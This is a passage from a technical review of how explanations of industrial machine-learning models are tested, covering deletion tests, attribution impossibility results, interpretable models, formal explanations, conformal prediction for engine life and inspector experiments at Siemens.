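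Jia and colleagues prefer zero as the replacement value for wafer maps because it is the normal background value. But zeros also put holes in the middle of the wafer, which real wafers do not have. Changing failed chips to working ones would be a more natural way to remove a defect, and simple to do on these maps, but the audit compared only zeros and blurring. It also reports no result for a random order in the blurred test, so it's unclear which heatmaps would still have beaten chance.

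### The check on MVTec AD

The audit included a smaller check on MVTec AD, the dataset of product photographs. The networks had already been trained on everyday photographs, and Jia and colleagues trained them further to separate good products from defective ones. They used one seed and set removed pixels to zero:

| Network | Deletion AUC, own heatmap | Deletion AUC, RISE | Overlap of own heatmap with the defect (IoU) |
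|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

ViT-Tiny's heatmaps matched the outlines of the real defects best but had the worst deletion score of the networks' own heatmaps. Anyone choosing by the outlines alone would have picked the heatmap that was worst at identifying what the model used. Grad-CAM, which had been close to useless on the wafers, gave the best result here. RISE went from best to worst for every network except ViT-Tiny, and a finer grid of masks did not generally help.

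The audit cannot show why the ranking changed, since the images, the task and the training all differed from the wafer test, though ViT-Tiny was again the least accurate network. The ranking may also have changed because a blank patch on a product looks like damage. If so, the probability of "defective" would stay high however well the heatmap had located the original defect, and a high AUC would reveal little about the explanation. This test, too, lacks a random order for comparison. The results are therefore good evidence that a plant should not carry over a ranking of methods from one dataset to another, but weak evidence about which method is best for product photographs.

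### An audit of remaining-useful-life predictions

*Do RUL explanations hold up?*, an October 2026 preprint by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, reports similar tests on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated engine data. Small neural networks predict an engine's remaining useful life (RUL) from its last 30 operating cycles, and each explanation assigns a value to every combination of sensor and cycle. Because the researchers scaled the readings so that zero is the training average, deleting a reading replaces it with an average one.

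These are the results for 40 test engines on the simplest of the four C-MAPSS subsets:

| Explanation | Network | Change in predicted RUL after removing the top 20% | Rank correlation under noise | Rank correlation between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | LSTM | 35.8 cycles | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | LSTM | 35.3 cycles | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | Transformer | 12.6 cycles | 0.98 | not tested |

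Noise did not distinguish between the methods. It was very small, at 5% of each sensor's standard deviation, a level the researchers chose by convention rather than from real sensor specifications. Retraining had a much larger effect. A correlation of 0.63 or 0.56 means that the two rankings were broadly similar but often placed individual readings differently, so an engineer should not rely on the exact order.

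Insertion led to the same conclusion as deletion. With only the top-ranked 20% of readings present, the predicted RUL differed from the original by about 11 or 12 cycles for occlusion and Integrated Gradients, and by 39 cycles for attention.

The comparison is confounded, so it doesn't show that attention is about a third as faithful as the other two methods. Attention was tested on a transformer, while Integrated Gradients and occlusion were tested on an LSTM, a network that processes the cycles one after another. The transformer may react less to missing readings. Attention also gives every sensor the same value within a cycle, so its top 20% consists of six entire cycles rather than the most important individual readings. Integrated Gradients and occlusion use zero as their reference or replacement value, which favours them in a test that sets readings to zero. Running occlusion on the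 transformer and deleting random readings from both networks' inputs would have made the comparison much fairer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the LSTM on two harder subsets with six operating conditions. Removing the 20% of readings that occlusion ranked highest changed the predicted RUL by 61 and 52 cycles, compared with 42 and 35 for Integrated Gradients. These figures come from only 20 engines and one training run per subset. The study supports using either method to find readings that matter to an LSTM of this kind. It also supports the advice against using attention to identify a suspect sensor, because attention calculated this way cannot distinguish between sensors.

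### Inputs that the model has never seen

The main objection to deletion tests, as to occlusion, is that the prediction may change because the altered input is unfamiliar, not because information is missing. For example, replacing three cycles of an overheating engine's exhaust temperature with the average creates a pattern that no real engine produces. The problem is especially obvious with anomaly detectors, because a blank patch is itself an anomaly and can raise the score that removing the original content was supposed to lower.

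Poolpol and colleagues show how much the replacement for removed parts of an image can affect a result. They compared several kinds of heatmap for a transformer that classifies breast scans, using four ways of removing parts of the image. When they filled the removed parts with an extreme black, removing parts in random order gave a deletion AUC of 0.355 and the heatmaps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test hardly distinguished them from chance. When they made the network ignore the removed parts, random order scored 0.512 and the best two heatmaps scored 0.336. Which of those two scored better depended on the replacement, but the differences were small enough that they could be chance. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, though a faithful heatmap should reflect a poor model as well as a good one.

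Insertion tests may be even more vulnerable because they start with an entirely artificial image. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were very unfamiliar to the network, while most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar images. Insertion gave more consistent rankings than deletion when they changed the replacement, but perhaps only because it gave higher scores to methods that quickly made the image look normal again.

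One remedy is to fill the gaps with realistic content. Lindl and colleagues used an image-generating network to do this when producing explanations, and the altered images were much closer to real ones than those filled with plain colours. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far two sets of images differ, was 6.7 compared with 30.5. Each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4, and repeated explanations agreed slightly less. But realistic filling can put back the evidence that the test is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow and the prediction stays the same. The same could happen in a factory with a classifier that relies on the texture of the conveyor belt.

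Another way to address the problem of unfamiliar blank areas is to retrain the network. In a test by Hooker and colleagues, which Poolpol and colleagues describe, researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from the images, train a new network on the altered images and measure how much accuracy it loses. Because the new network has been trained on images with blank areas, a loss of accuracy is better evidence that the removed pixels carried useful information. Several explanation methods did little better than a random ranking in this test. For a plant, the disadvantage is that the test examines a new network, not the one on the line. If the removed pixels showed a crack but a shadow elsewhere also indicated the defect, the new network could learn to use the shadow, and the test would wrongly suggest that the original network had not needed the crack. Repeated training also takes a lot of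 computation.

Developers can also look for a replacement that suits the model. Some transformers can leave out a patch, as in the breast-scan study. For other networks, Picard and colleagues generate an image that produces almost no activity in the second-to-last layer, and take their replacement pixels from it. Among the replacements they tested, this gave the best compromise between removing information and keeping the input similar to the training data, though they do not claim it is perfect.

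The most practical approach for a plant is to test several quite different replacements and report all the results. If a ranking beats random order whether the replacement is zeros, average values or material from a good part, its success is unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of one replacement. If it beats random order with only one of them, as ViT-Tiny's heatmaps did in the comparison between networks, the plant should treat the explanation as unproven for its purpose.

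### A test record for the plant

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that a report for maintenance engineers include the model's accuracy, a deletion curve and the agreement between training seeds. Jia and colleagues want developers to begin by stating what the explanation is for, and to add a random order, RISE and a second replacement. Neither study sets a pass mark, so the plant would have to agree one with the supplier before the tests. A short record could contain the following:

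| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Intended use of the explanation | Determines which tests matter most, such as overlap for guiding an inspector or deletion for checking the model |
| Model version, data split and accuracy on unseen lots or machines | Ties the results to the installed model and shows whether it predicts well enough to be worth explaining |
| Explanation method, settings and reference input | Allows somebody else to reproduce the explanation |
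| Deletion curve beside a random order on the same model | Shows whether the highlighted inputs affect the prediction more than others do |
| The same curves with at least two other replacements | Shows whether the result depends on one kind of artificial input |
| Result with randomised weights | Catches explanations that ignore what the model has learned |
| Stability under the noise and lighting changes measured on site | Shows whether ordinary variation changes the explanation when the prediction stays the same |
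| Agreement between at least three training runs | Warns engineers how far the ranking may change after an update |
| Overlap with marked defects or confirmed faults, recorded separately | Measures how well the explanation points to the problem, without counting this as faithfulness |
| Number of blank or nearly identical heatmaps | Reveals failures that an average score can hide |
| Events that require a new test, such as retraining or a new camera | Prevents the plant from relying on results for a system it no longer uses |

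## What can be proved about an explanation

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, while the tests in the previous section show only how an explanation performs on the inputs tried. Researchers have proved that SHAP and similar methods cannot reliably answer some questions engineers use them to answer. They have also found statements about a model or its errors that they can guarantee. Whether a proof is useful in a plant depends on exactly what it proves and whether its assumptions hold there.

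### What an attribution can hide

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using a feature's attribution to predict how a small change in that feature would affect the model's output can be no better than guessing. For example, suppose a bearing is at 80 °C, the model predicts a failure risk of 0.60, and temperature has an attribution of 0.50. An engineer may be unable to tell from these numbers whether cooling the bearing a little would lower the predicted risk.

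A model with a single sensor is enough to see why. The reference input is 60 °C, and these three models all predict the same risk at 60 °C and at 80 °C:

| Model | Risk at 60 °C (reference) | Risk at 78 °C | Risk at 80 °C (actual) | Attribution of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises steadily | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B: peaks at 76 °C, then falls | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C: levels off at 70 °C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

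Cooling the bearing by two degrees lowers the predicted risk in model A, raises it in model B and makes no difference in model C. The attribution is 0.50 in all three because it must equal the difference between the predictions at 80 °C and 60 °C. A network could learn model B's behavior from a plant where staff always repaired machines that went above 76 °C, so that few of the hottest machines failed. An attribution of 0 is no safer to interpret, because a model could predict 0.10 at both temperatures and still jump to 0.90 at 81 °C.

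The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction for the reference data. It is linear if, for any model that adds up one curve per sensor, each sensor gets the attribution its curve would get alone.

The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the sensor can take any value in an interval around the current reading, and that some of the reference data lie outside the range the engineer is asking about. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the current reading with simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

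Suppose the engineer uses the attribution to decide whether the risk rises or falls with temperature. Let specificity be the probability of recognising a rising model and sensitivity the probability of recognising a falling one, each taken for the model on which the engineer does worst. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "rising" scores 1 and 0. No way of reading the attribution can do better than this. The proof uses much the same idea as the table. For any behaviour near 80 °C and any attribution, some model has both, because one can change its curve at temperatures further from 80 °C until it produces that attribution.

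This is a worst-case result, and attributions may be more reliable for a network trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets, none of them industrial. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution had correctly indicated which way the output would move, or whether it would move much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on images all the methods were close to chance. The image result is weaker evidence about heatmaps, because the researchers tested single pixels and people look at whole regions.

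This is consistent with the good deletion results for Integrated Gradients on the simulated engines. A deletion test changes readings to a replacement value, and an attribution describes the effect of that kind of large change. It is a mistake to use an attribution to predict the effect of a small change.

### Asking the model directly

An engineer who wants to know what the model would output at 78 °C can change the temperature to 78 °C, leave the other readings as they are, and run it. To find out whether any temperature between 70 °C and 80 °C would clear the alarm, the engineer can try each whole degree, which takes 11 runs.

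Something could still happen between two whole degrees, so a guarantee needs a limit on how steeply the prediction can change. With such a limit, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how likely random trials are to reveal that a model reacts to a sensor:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in the prediction that matters, L is the steepest possible slope, δ is the range of readings to search and n is the number of runs. The test never reports a reaction where there is none. If ε is 0.01, L is 1 and δ is 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. At five milliseconds per run, that takes less than two minutes, which is fine for a developer but too slow for an inspector at the line. Finding a trustworthy value of L for a large network is also difficult.

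We can only answer a question this way if it is precise. "Why did the alarm go off?" is too vague because it does not specify which readings to change, by how much, or what counts as a difference. The answer also describes only the model. The test changes a bearing's temperature reading and keeps every other reading fixed, but cooling a real bearing also changes the oil's viscosity and perhaps the vibration.

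### Rankings of duplicate sensors

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims that no ranking of sensors that carry nearly the same information can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair in order.

Suppose sensors A and B are duplicates, and retraining produces one accurate model that relies mostly on A and another that relies mostly on B. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other, so it is not stable. A ranking that always puts A first is stable but unfaithful to the second model. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave A and B tied.

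A computer has checked the preprint's proof, which rules out logical errors, but the proof cannot establish that a given plant's models disagree in this way. If they do, a developer should group duplicate sensors on the screen and show one value per group, labelled, for example, "oil temperature, two sensors". The technician loses no useful information unless one of the sensors is faulty.

### The case for models that people can read

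If an explanation can mislead even when calculated correctly, a plant might do better with a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for inherently interpretable models wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Most of her examples come from criminal justice and medicine, but one is a maintenance project.

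Her first argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which. Even when its predictions match the model's, it can use inputs that the model ignores. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review, similarly argues that small trees and rule lists that imitate a maintenance model are most likely to misrepresent it where the boundary between alarm and no alarm is complicated, which may well be where an engineer needs help.

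Her second argument is that simple models often lose little or no accuracy compared with complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from repair tickets, inspection results and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models mattered more, because it helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions, and the most accurate models the team found used only a few meaningful inputs. However, the team published its work in 2010, so the comparison predates most modern neural networks.

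Rudin also offers a theory, though not a proof, of why accurate readable models might be common. Limited data usually allow many different models to perform about equally well, she argues, and the larger this group is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. There is evidence that different models often perform alike. In *Enhancing Manufacturing Quality Prediction Models through the Integration of Explainability Methods* (2024), two complex models predicted a quality measure from 100 samples with average errors of 4.58% and 4.88%. But both models combine many decision trees, so their similar results do not show that a single small tree would do as well.

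Simple models can be hard to find. One way to build a rule list is to minimise the share of training examples it gets wrong plus a penalty for its length:

cost = share misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an additional rule must correct at least 1% of the examples to be worth including. Finding the best list is computationally hard, and choosing sensible inputs requires people who know the machine. Rudin accepts this extra work for important decisions. She proposes that regulators forbid opaque models where an equally accurate readable one exists. Her milder proposal is to require sellers to report how well readable models perform on the same task. A plant could put this milder requirement into a purchasing contract without waiting for a regulator.

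### A readable model in practice

The explainable boosting machine, which the dairy plant study used, is a good example of what "readable" means. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) gives its formula:

prediction = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

β₀ is a constant, fᵢ is a curve for sensor i, and fᵢⱼ is a chart for a pair of sensors. An engineer can look up each contribution and add them. In the earlier example with high vibration and temperature, a model of this kind could have a constant of 0.10 and contributions of 0.20 from vibration, 0.10 from temperature and 0.20 from the two together, which makes 0.60. These numbers are the calculation itself, so there is no question of whether they are faithful to it.

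*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work in which such models were about as accurate as XGBoost and random forests, which also combine many trees. At the dairy plant, Mhapsekar and colleagues compared an explainable boosting machine with a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a weighted sum of the readings. The boosting machine classified all 258 test records correctly (95% confidence interval 98.6% to 100%). The support vector machine got one wrong (99.61%), but the researchers had used the test records to choose its settings. When they chose the settings without those records, it got two wrong (99.22%).

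Those figures are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Two errors in 258 could easily be chance, and a linear model is already fairly easy to interpret. Because the labels came from a simple cutoff, a single if-then rule would have scored 100% too. Records from the same recording sessions also appeared in both the training and the test data. The boosting machine needed the least memory, energy and time of the supervised models, which is a more useful finding for a small on-site computer.

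### Where readability runs out

Rules are hard to apply to photographs because a rule about a single pixel means nothing. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of the image with prototypes, which are typical parts it has picked out of the training images, and adds up the similarities to reach a decision. At an inspection station, it might show a solder joint beside a cracked joint from the training images and report that the two are alike. She says such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, though harder to train.

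The comparison is part of the calculation, but the network measures similarity with learned numbers that nobody can interpret. The inspector learns that two joints are alike, but not whether the crack or the reflection makes them alike. PatchCore's distances have the same limitation.

Sensor data can be just as obscure. A five-line rule about the Scania trucks' anonymous features would be short but uninformative. Rudin's claim about accuracy is explicitly about meaningful inputs. A simple model sometimes works only after engineers have turned raw vibration data into dozens of statistics, and much of the complexity is then in that step.

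Some relationships also don't fit into a few charts. Suppose a motor overheats only when the load is high, the fan is slow and the air is warm. A model limited to pairs of sensors can only approximate this. *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions* (2021) notes that additive models tend to be inaccurate on such data. Adding charts helps, but 20 sensors have 190 possible pairs. *BAM* (2026) restricts the model to a few simple two-input charts and comes close to the accuracy of models with ordinary pair charts. Its accuracy rises with the number of charts, so keeping them few does sacrifice a little accuracy here.

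A model can also be readable and still be wrong about the machine, as the dairy plant's model may be. Readability helps here only if someone who knows the machine reads the rules and objects to the wrong ones. The process in the wind-farm study includes such a review. The developers first train the most accurate model they can, then let an expert remove or add terms, accepting that the result may be less accurate.

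For tables of meaningful sensor readings, a plant has good reason to ask for a readable model first and to accept an opaque one only if it clearly performs better on unseen machines. The case for this is much weaker with photographs, where the available models are only partly readable.

### Formal explanations

A formal explanation is a set of inputs that provably guarantees the model's output. Suppose a machine has this alarm rule:

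Alarm if temperature exceeds 90 and vibration exceeds 7, or if pressure is below 2.

The machine's temperature reads 95, its vibration 8 and its pressure 5, so the alarm is on. If temperature stays at 95 and vibration at 8, the alarm stays on at any pressure, so these two readings together are sufficient for the alarm. Neither is sufficient alone, because the alarm would clear if vibration fell to 3 or if temperature fell to 80.

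*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines such a set as minimal if removing any one input breaks the guarantee. Temperature and vibration form a minimal explanation. All three readings together are also sufficient, but not minimal. There can be several minimal explanations. If the pressure were 1, pressure alone would be a minimal explanation, and so would temperature and vibration together. The smallest, here pressure alone, is the minimum explanation.

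Software finds a minimal explanation by starting with all inputs fixed and releasing them one at a time. An input stays released only if a verification program finds no permitted values of the released inputs that would change the output. In the example, the software can release pressure, but not temperature or vibration. The explanation can depend on the order in which inputs are tried. Suppose an alarm goes off if either of two duplicate temperature sensors exceeds 90, and both read 95. The software can release whichever sensor it tries first, but then has to keep the other fixed. Testing each sensor separately and releasing both would be a mistake, because the alarm would not go off if both read below 90.

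A formal explanation depends on how far the readings may vary, just as an attribution depends on the reference input. Suppose temperature may vary only between 92 and 98, vibration between 7.5 and 8.5, and pressure between 4 and 6. The alarm stays on for all readings within these ranges, so the explanation is an empty set. If temperature may instead vary between 89 and 101, the explanation is temperature alone. A report that omits the permitted ranges is therefore incomplete.

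The guarantee also covers only the rule. It holds even if the temperature sensor is faulty, the threshold of 90 is badly chosen or the bearing is in perfect condition. A technician can disregard the pressure when working out why the alarm is on, but the guarantee does not show that anything is wrong with the machine.

### How far the proofs scale

Short rules and small trees are easy to check. Random forests and neural networks are hard, because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. Boumazouza and colleagues, who work at Airbus and several research institutes, combined a fast approximate check with an exact one and obtained minimal explanations for four small networks:

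| Network | Image size | Average number of inputs in the explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 28 × 28 | 224 | 14 seconds |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 28 × 28 | 114 | 34 seconds |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 32 × 32 | 333 | 9 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 32 × 32 | 322 | 138 seconds |

These networks are tiny by industrial standards. The first has two hidden layers of ten units each. Its explanations contain 224 of the 784 pixels, which is a lot for a person to make sense of.

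The fast check calculates an upper and a lower limit for the network's output over all permitted changes. If the decision stays the same even at the worse limit, the proof is valid. Otherwise, the decision may still be safe, but the program cannot prove this and keeps the input in the explanation. The limits are looser for deeper networks, so the explanations become larger than necessary.

On ResNet-2B, a network with two residual blocks for 32 × 32 pixel photographs, the exact method ran out of time or memory. The fast method alone took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. It removed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels from the explanation, although the paper gives only 241 for the complete procedure. Either way, more than half of the image remained in the explanation, and nobody knows how much of that was necessary. A 224 × 224 pixel inspection photograph has 49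 times as many pixels, and the classifiers for such photographs are usually much larger.

The permitted changes were also small, at 5% of the brightness range for the digits, 1% for the traffic signs and less than 1% for ResNet-2B. Such a proof covers slight camera noise but not a new lamp or a reflection from a neighbouring component.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time by starting with a smaller network that stands in for the original and refining it only as far as necessary. The resulting explanations are provably valid for the original network, and the user can stop early with one that is sufficient but not yet minimal. An ordinary imitation of the model lacks this guarantee. For instance, a proof about the rules that accompany the compressor alarm in Porto would not necessarily hold for the autoencoder that raises the alarm.

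For now, formal explanations are realistic for alarm rules, small decision trees and perhaps small neural networks that take input from a few sensors, but not for the image classifiers in most inspection research.

### Guaranteeing the error instead of the reason

A maintenance planner may care less about why a model predicts 60 remaining cycles than about how far off the prediction could be. Conformal prediction addresses this by adding an interval to the prediction of any model, however opaque. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (Javanmardi and Hüllermeier, 2022) applies the method to remaining useful life (RUL) predictions for simulated aircraft engines.

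The basic method sets aside some engines that the model has not been trained on and whose true RUL is known. It calculates the absolute error for each, sorts the errors and takes the one at this position, rounded up:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α)

Here n is the number of calibration engines and α is the share of misses the planner will accept. With 99 engines and 90% coverage, k is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 25 cycles, the method extends every new prediction by 25 cycles in each direction, so a prediction of 60 cycles becomes an interval from 35 to 85.

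The guarantee comes from ranking the errors by size. If the new engine is the same kind of engine as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. In 90 of those ranks, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so the guarantee also holds for a bad model, whose larger errors produce wider intervals.

The formula also shows how much data a guarantee needs. With eight engines and 90% coverage, k is 9, but there are only eight errors. A plant therefore needs at least nine calibration failures for 90% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. The Metro do Porto data contain three failures, enough for 75% coverage at most. This method cannot provide the evidence needed for an automatic shutdown that must work almost every time.

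The interval treats early and late failures alike, although an early failure is much worse for the planner. One remedy is to sort the signed errors (prediction minus true RUL) and subtract the 90th smallest from each new prediction. The engine then has a 90% probability of lasting at least as long as the adjusted prediction.

### Why 90% is only an average

The guarantee applies to engines as a group, so it can hold even when coverage is much lower for one kind of engine. Suppose 80 of 100 engines work in clean air and 20 in desert dust. If the intervals contain the true RUL for 78 of the clean-air engines and 12 of the desert engines, coverage is 90% overall but only 60% for the desert engines.

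Coverage also depends on which engines are in the calibration set. With 99 independent engines, long-run coverage is typically about three percentage points above or below 90%.

The basic method compounds this problem by giving every engine an interval of the same width. Predictions for the simulated engines were more accurate close to failure, so a fixed width is too wide there and too narrow earlier. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier tested two ways of varying the width. One divides each error by a second model's estimate of how difficult the case is. The other trains two models to predict a low and a high value for the RUL, then uses the calibration errors to widen or narrow the gap between them. The second gave the narrowest intervals on average. Both can improve the intervals for the engines in the desert, but the guarantee still holds only on average over all engines.

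It also depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration engines and the new engine makes no difference to the statistics. Drift breaks this condition. If a plant changes its lubricant or runs its machines harder, last year's errors no longer indicate how large this year's will be.

A new type of failure can reduce coverage even more. Suppose all 99 calibration engines failed from fan wear, but a fifth of new engines then fail from a seal defect that was absent from the model's training data. If the intervals miss all of these failures and still cover 90% of the others, overall coverage falls to 72%. The intervals may stay the same width, so the planner may see nothing unusual.

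A weighted version of the method gives more influence to calibration data that resemble the new case. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier multiplied a calibration record's weight by 0.99 for each cycle between it and the new case, so a record 100 cycles away had about 0.37 times the weight of one from the same cycle. Weighting gave the best coverage in their tests. But the guarantee is weaker when exchangeability fails, and weighting cannot make up for a failure type missing from the data.

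The plant can keep checking coverage as engines fail. Of 20 failures, about two should fall outside their 90% intervals. Five or more would happen by chance only about 4% of the time and would be a good reason to recalibrate. But the check stops working if the planner replaces every engine before it fails.

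## What experiments show about inspectors' decisions

To find out whether a heatmap improves inspectors' decisions about parts, researchers have to give it to some inspectors and withhold it from others. The tests and proofs described so far involved no such decisions, but the Siemens experiment made this comparison with factory workers. Two laboratory experiments did the same with pictures of chocolate bars and also tested what happens when the heatmap highlights the wrong spot.

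### The Siemens experiment

The experiment took place in June and July 2021 with 56 workers with quality control experience, the entire available workforce of one shift. Senoner and colleagues excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had worked for an average of 13.8 years. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either the quality score alone or the score with a heatmap, and the published percentages fit groups of 22 and 26. All of them judged the same 200 images without being told how accurate the model was.

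| | Balanced accuracy | Defect detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score only | 88.6% | 82.0% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% |
| Model alone, with a cutoff of 90 | 95.6% | 92.9% |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the defect detection rate by 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4). Workers in both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heatmap did not slow them down. The result held when the researchers put the excluded workers back into the analysis.

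In the table, workers who saw only the score did clearly worse than the model alone, so on these numbers the factory would have been better off letting the model decide. Workers with the heatmap roughly matched the model. Nineteen of the 26 beat it, but the group's average lead was 0.7 points of balanced accuracy, less than the 1.8 points that a single defective board is worth. Nobody inspected the boards without the model's score, so the experiment can't show how either group compares with unaided inspectors.

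### Where the gain came from

The percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of boards. These are averages per worker, calculated from the published (and therefore slightly rounded) results:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards approved, out of 28 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected, out of 172 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Correct predictions overruled, out of 195 | 12.7 | 2.7 | |
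| Wrong predictions followed, out of 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | |

The heatmap reduced each worker's mistakes by between ten and eleven on average. Workers avoided about ten of these mistakes by overruling fewer of the model's correct predictions, and only about half a mistake by following fewer of its wrong ones.

A likely reason is that a worker who sees a low score and finds nothing wrong within a few seconds concludes that the model has made a mistake. The heatmap shows the worker where to look again. Senoner and colleagues go further and propose that experts check the model's reasoning against their own knowledge of the product. But when they repeated the task with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, the heatmap still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and defect detection by 11.3. These people knew almost nothing about the product and gained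 nearly as much as the experts, which suggests that most of the improvement came from pointing to the right spot.

A heatmap did not always stop workers from approving a defective board. The 26 workers with heatmaps did so about 51 times in all. They followed only four of the model's wrong predictions, so the model had missed the defect in at most four of these cases. In the other 47 or so, the model had correctly given the board a low score, and the worker approved it anyway.

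The evidence about wrong predictions is much weaker than it appears because all of it comes from the same five boards. Workers with heatmaps overruled the model in 96.9% of 130 decisions, compared with 86.4% of 110 decisions in the other group, and the difference is statistically significant. The significance test accounts for the possibility that other workers would have behaved differently, but not for the possibility that five other mistakes by the model would have come with more misleading heatmaps.

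The type of heatmap also limits how far the result carries. Senoner and colleagues trained the model on 200 further images, all of faultless boards, and used anomaly maps, for which they cite the structural similarity method of Bergmann and colleagues. They class such maps as post-hoc explanations. But such a map is usually part of the score's own calculation, and a deviation from good boards is exactly what an inspector wants to find. The experiment is therefore good evidence for anomaly maps on circuit boards and weak evidence for Grad-CAM and other methods for classifiers. (Siemens also funded one of the researchers, though the funders had no control over the study.)

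### Radiologists with the same kind of help

The companion experiment in the same paper is closer to the case of a classifier. In early 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven did. All the radiologists received a model's score, and Senoner and colleagues also gave about half of them a heatmap of the regions most relevant to the score. This model was weaker than the one in Zug. Alone, it had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% and found five of the seven images with lesions.

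Radiologists' balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score only and 83.8% with the heatmap, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Of the 43 images without lesions, radiologists reported a lesion in about 14 when they had no heatmap and in about 10 when they had one.

What they did with the model's predictions differs from the factory in one respect:

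| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiology: correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiology: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The radiologists with heatmaps followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Following a wrong prediction is known as overreliance, and the heatmaps may have increased it. The overall result was still positive because the model was right on 45 of the 50 images. The evidence for increased overreliance is weak, since it again comes from only the five images the model got wrong, and the difference is about a third of an image per radiologist. The paper reports a significance test for the difference in following correct predictions but not for the difference in following wrong ones.

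If the difference is real, it probably depends on how easily people can check what the heatmap marks. A worker in Zug could compare a marked capacitor with the reference image and see at once whether it was the right one. A radiologist who looks at a marked shadow still has to judge whether it is a lesion, and the mark itself may influence that judgment. In factories, a missing screw is easy to verify, but a faint discolouration on cast metal takes judgment, as the shadow does. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the field, reports that other medical studies also found both positive and negative effects of explanations and of displays of the model's uncertainty.

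### When defects are rare

When defects are rare, most alarms are false, as in the earlier example with one defective board in a thousand. If 0.5% of the boards in a batch of 10,000 were defective, the model from Zug would flag about 46 of the 50 defective boards and about 174 of the good ones, so 21% of its alarms would be real. In the experiment, where 14% of the boards were defective, 90% of its alarms were real. The 21% is a rough estimate because it rests on only three false alarms in the experiment. The true share of good boards flagged could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.4% and 5%, which would mean 40 to 500 false alarms in the batch.

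At ten seconds per board, an inspector on such a line would see an alarm about every eight minutes and a real defect about every half hour. Four out of five alarms would come with a heatmap that marks a spot where nothing is wrong. In the experiment, by contrast, nine out of ten low scores the workers saw were justified, so they had good reason to take the marked spot seriously. An inspector who has checked a dozen harmless spots in a row may look less carefully at the next one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which frequent false alarms added to the work of checking and disrupted the task.

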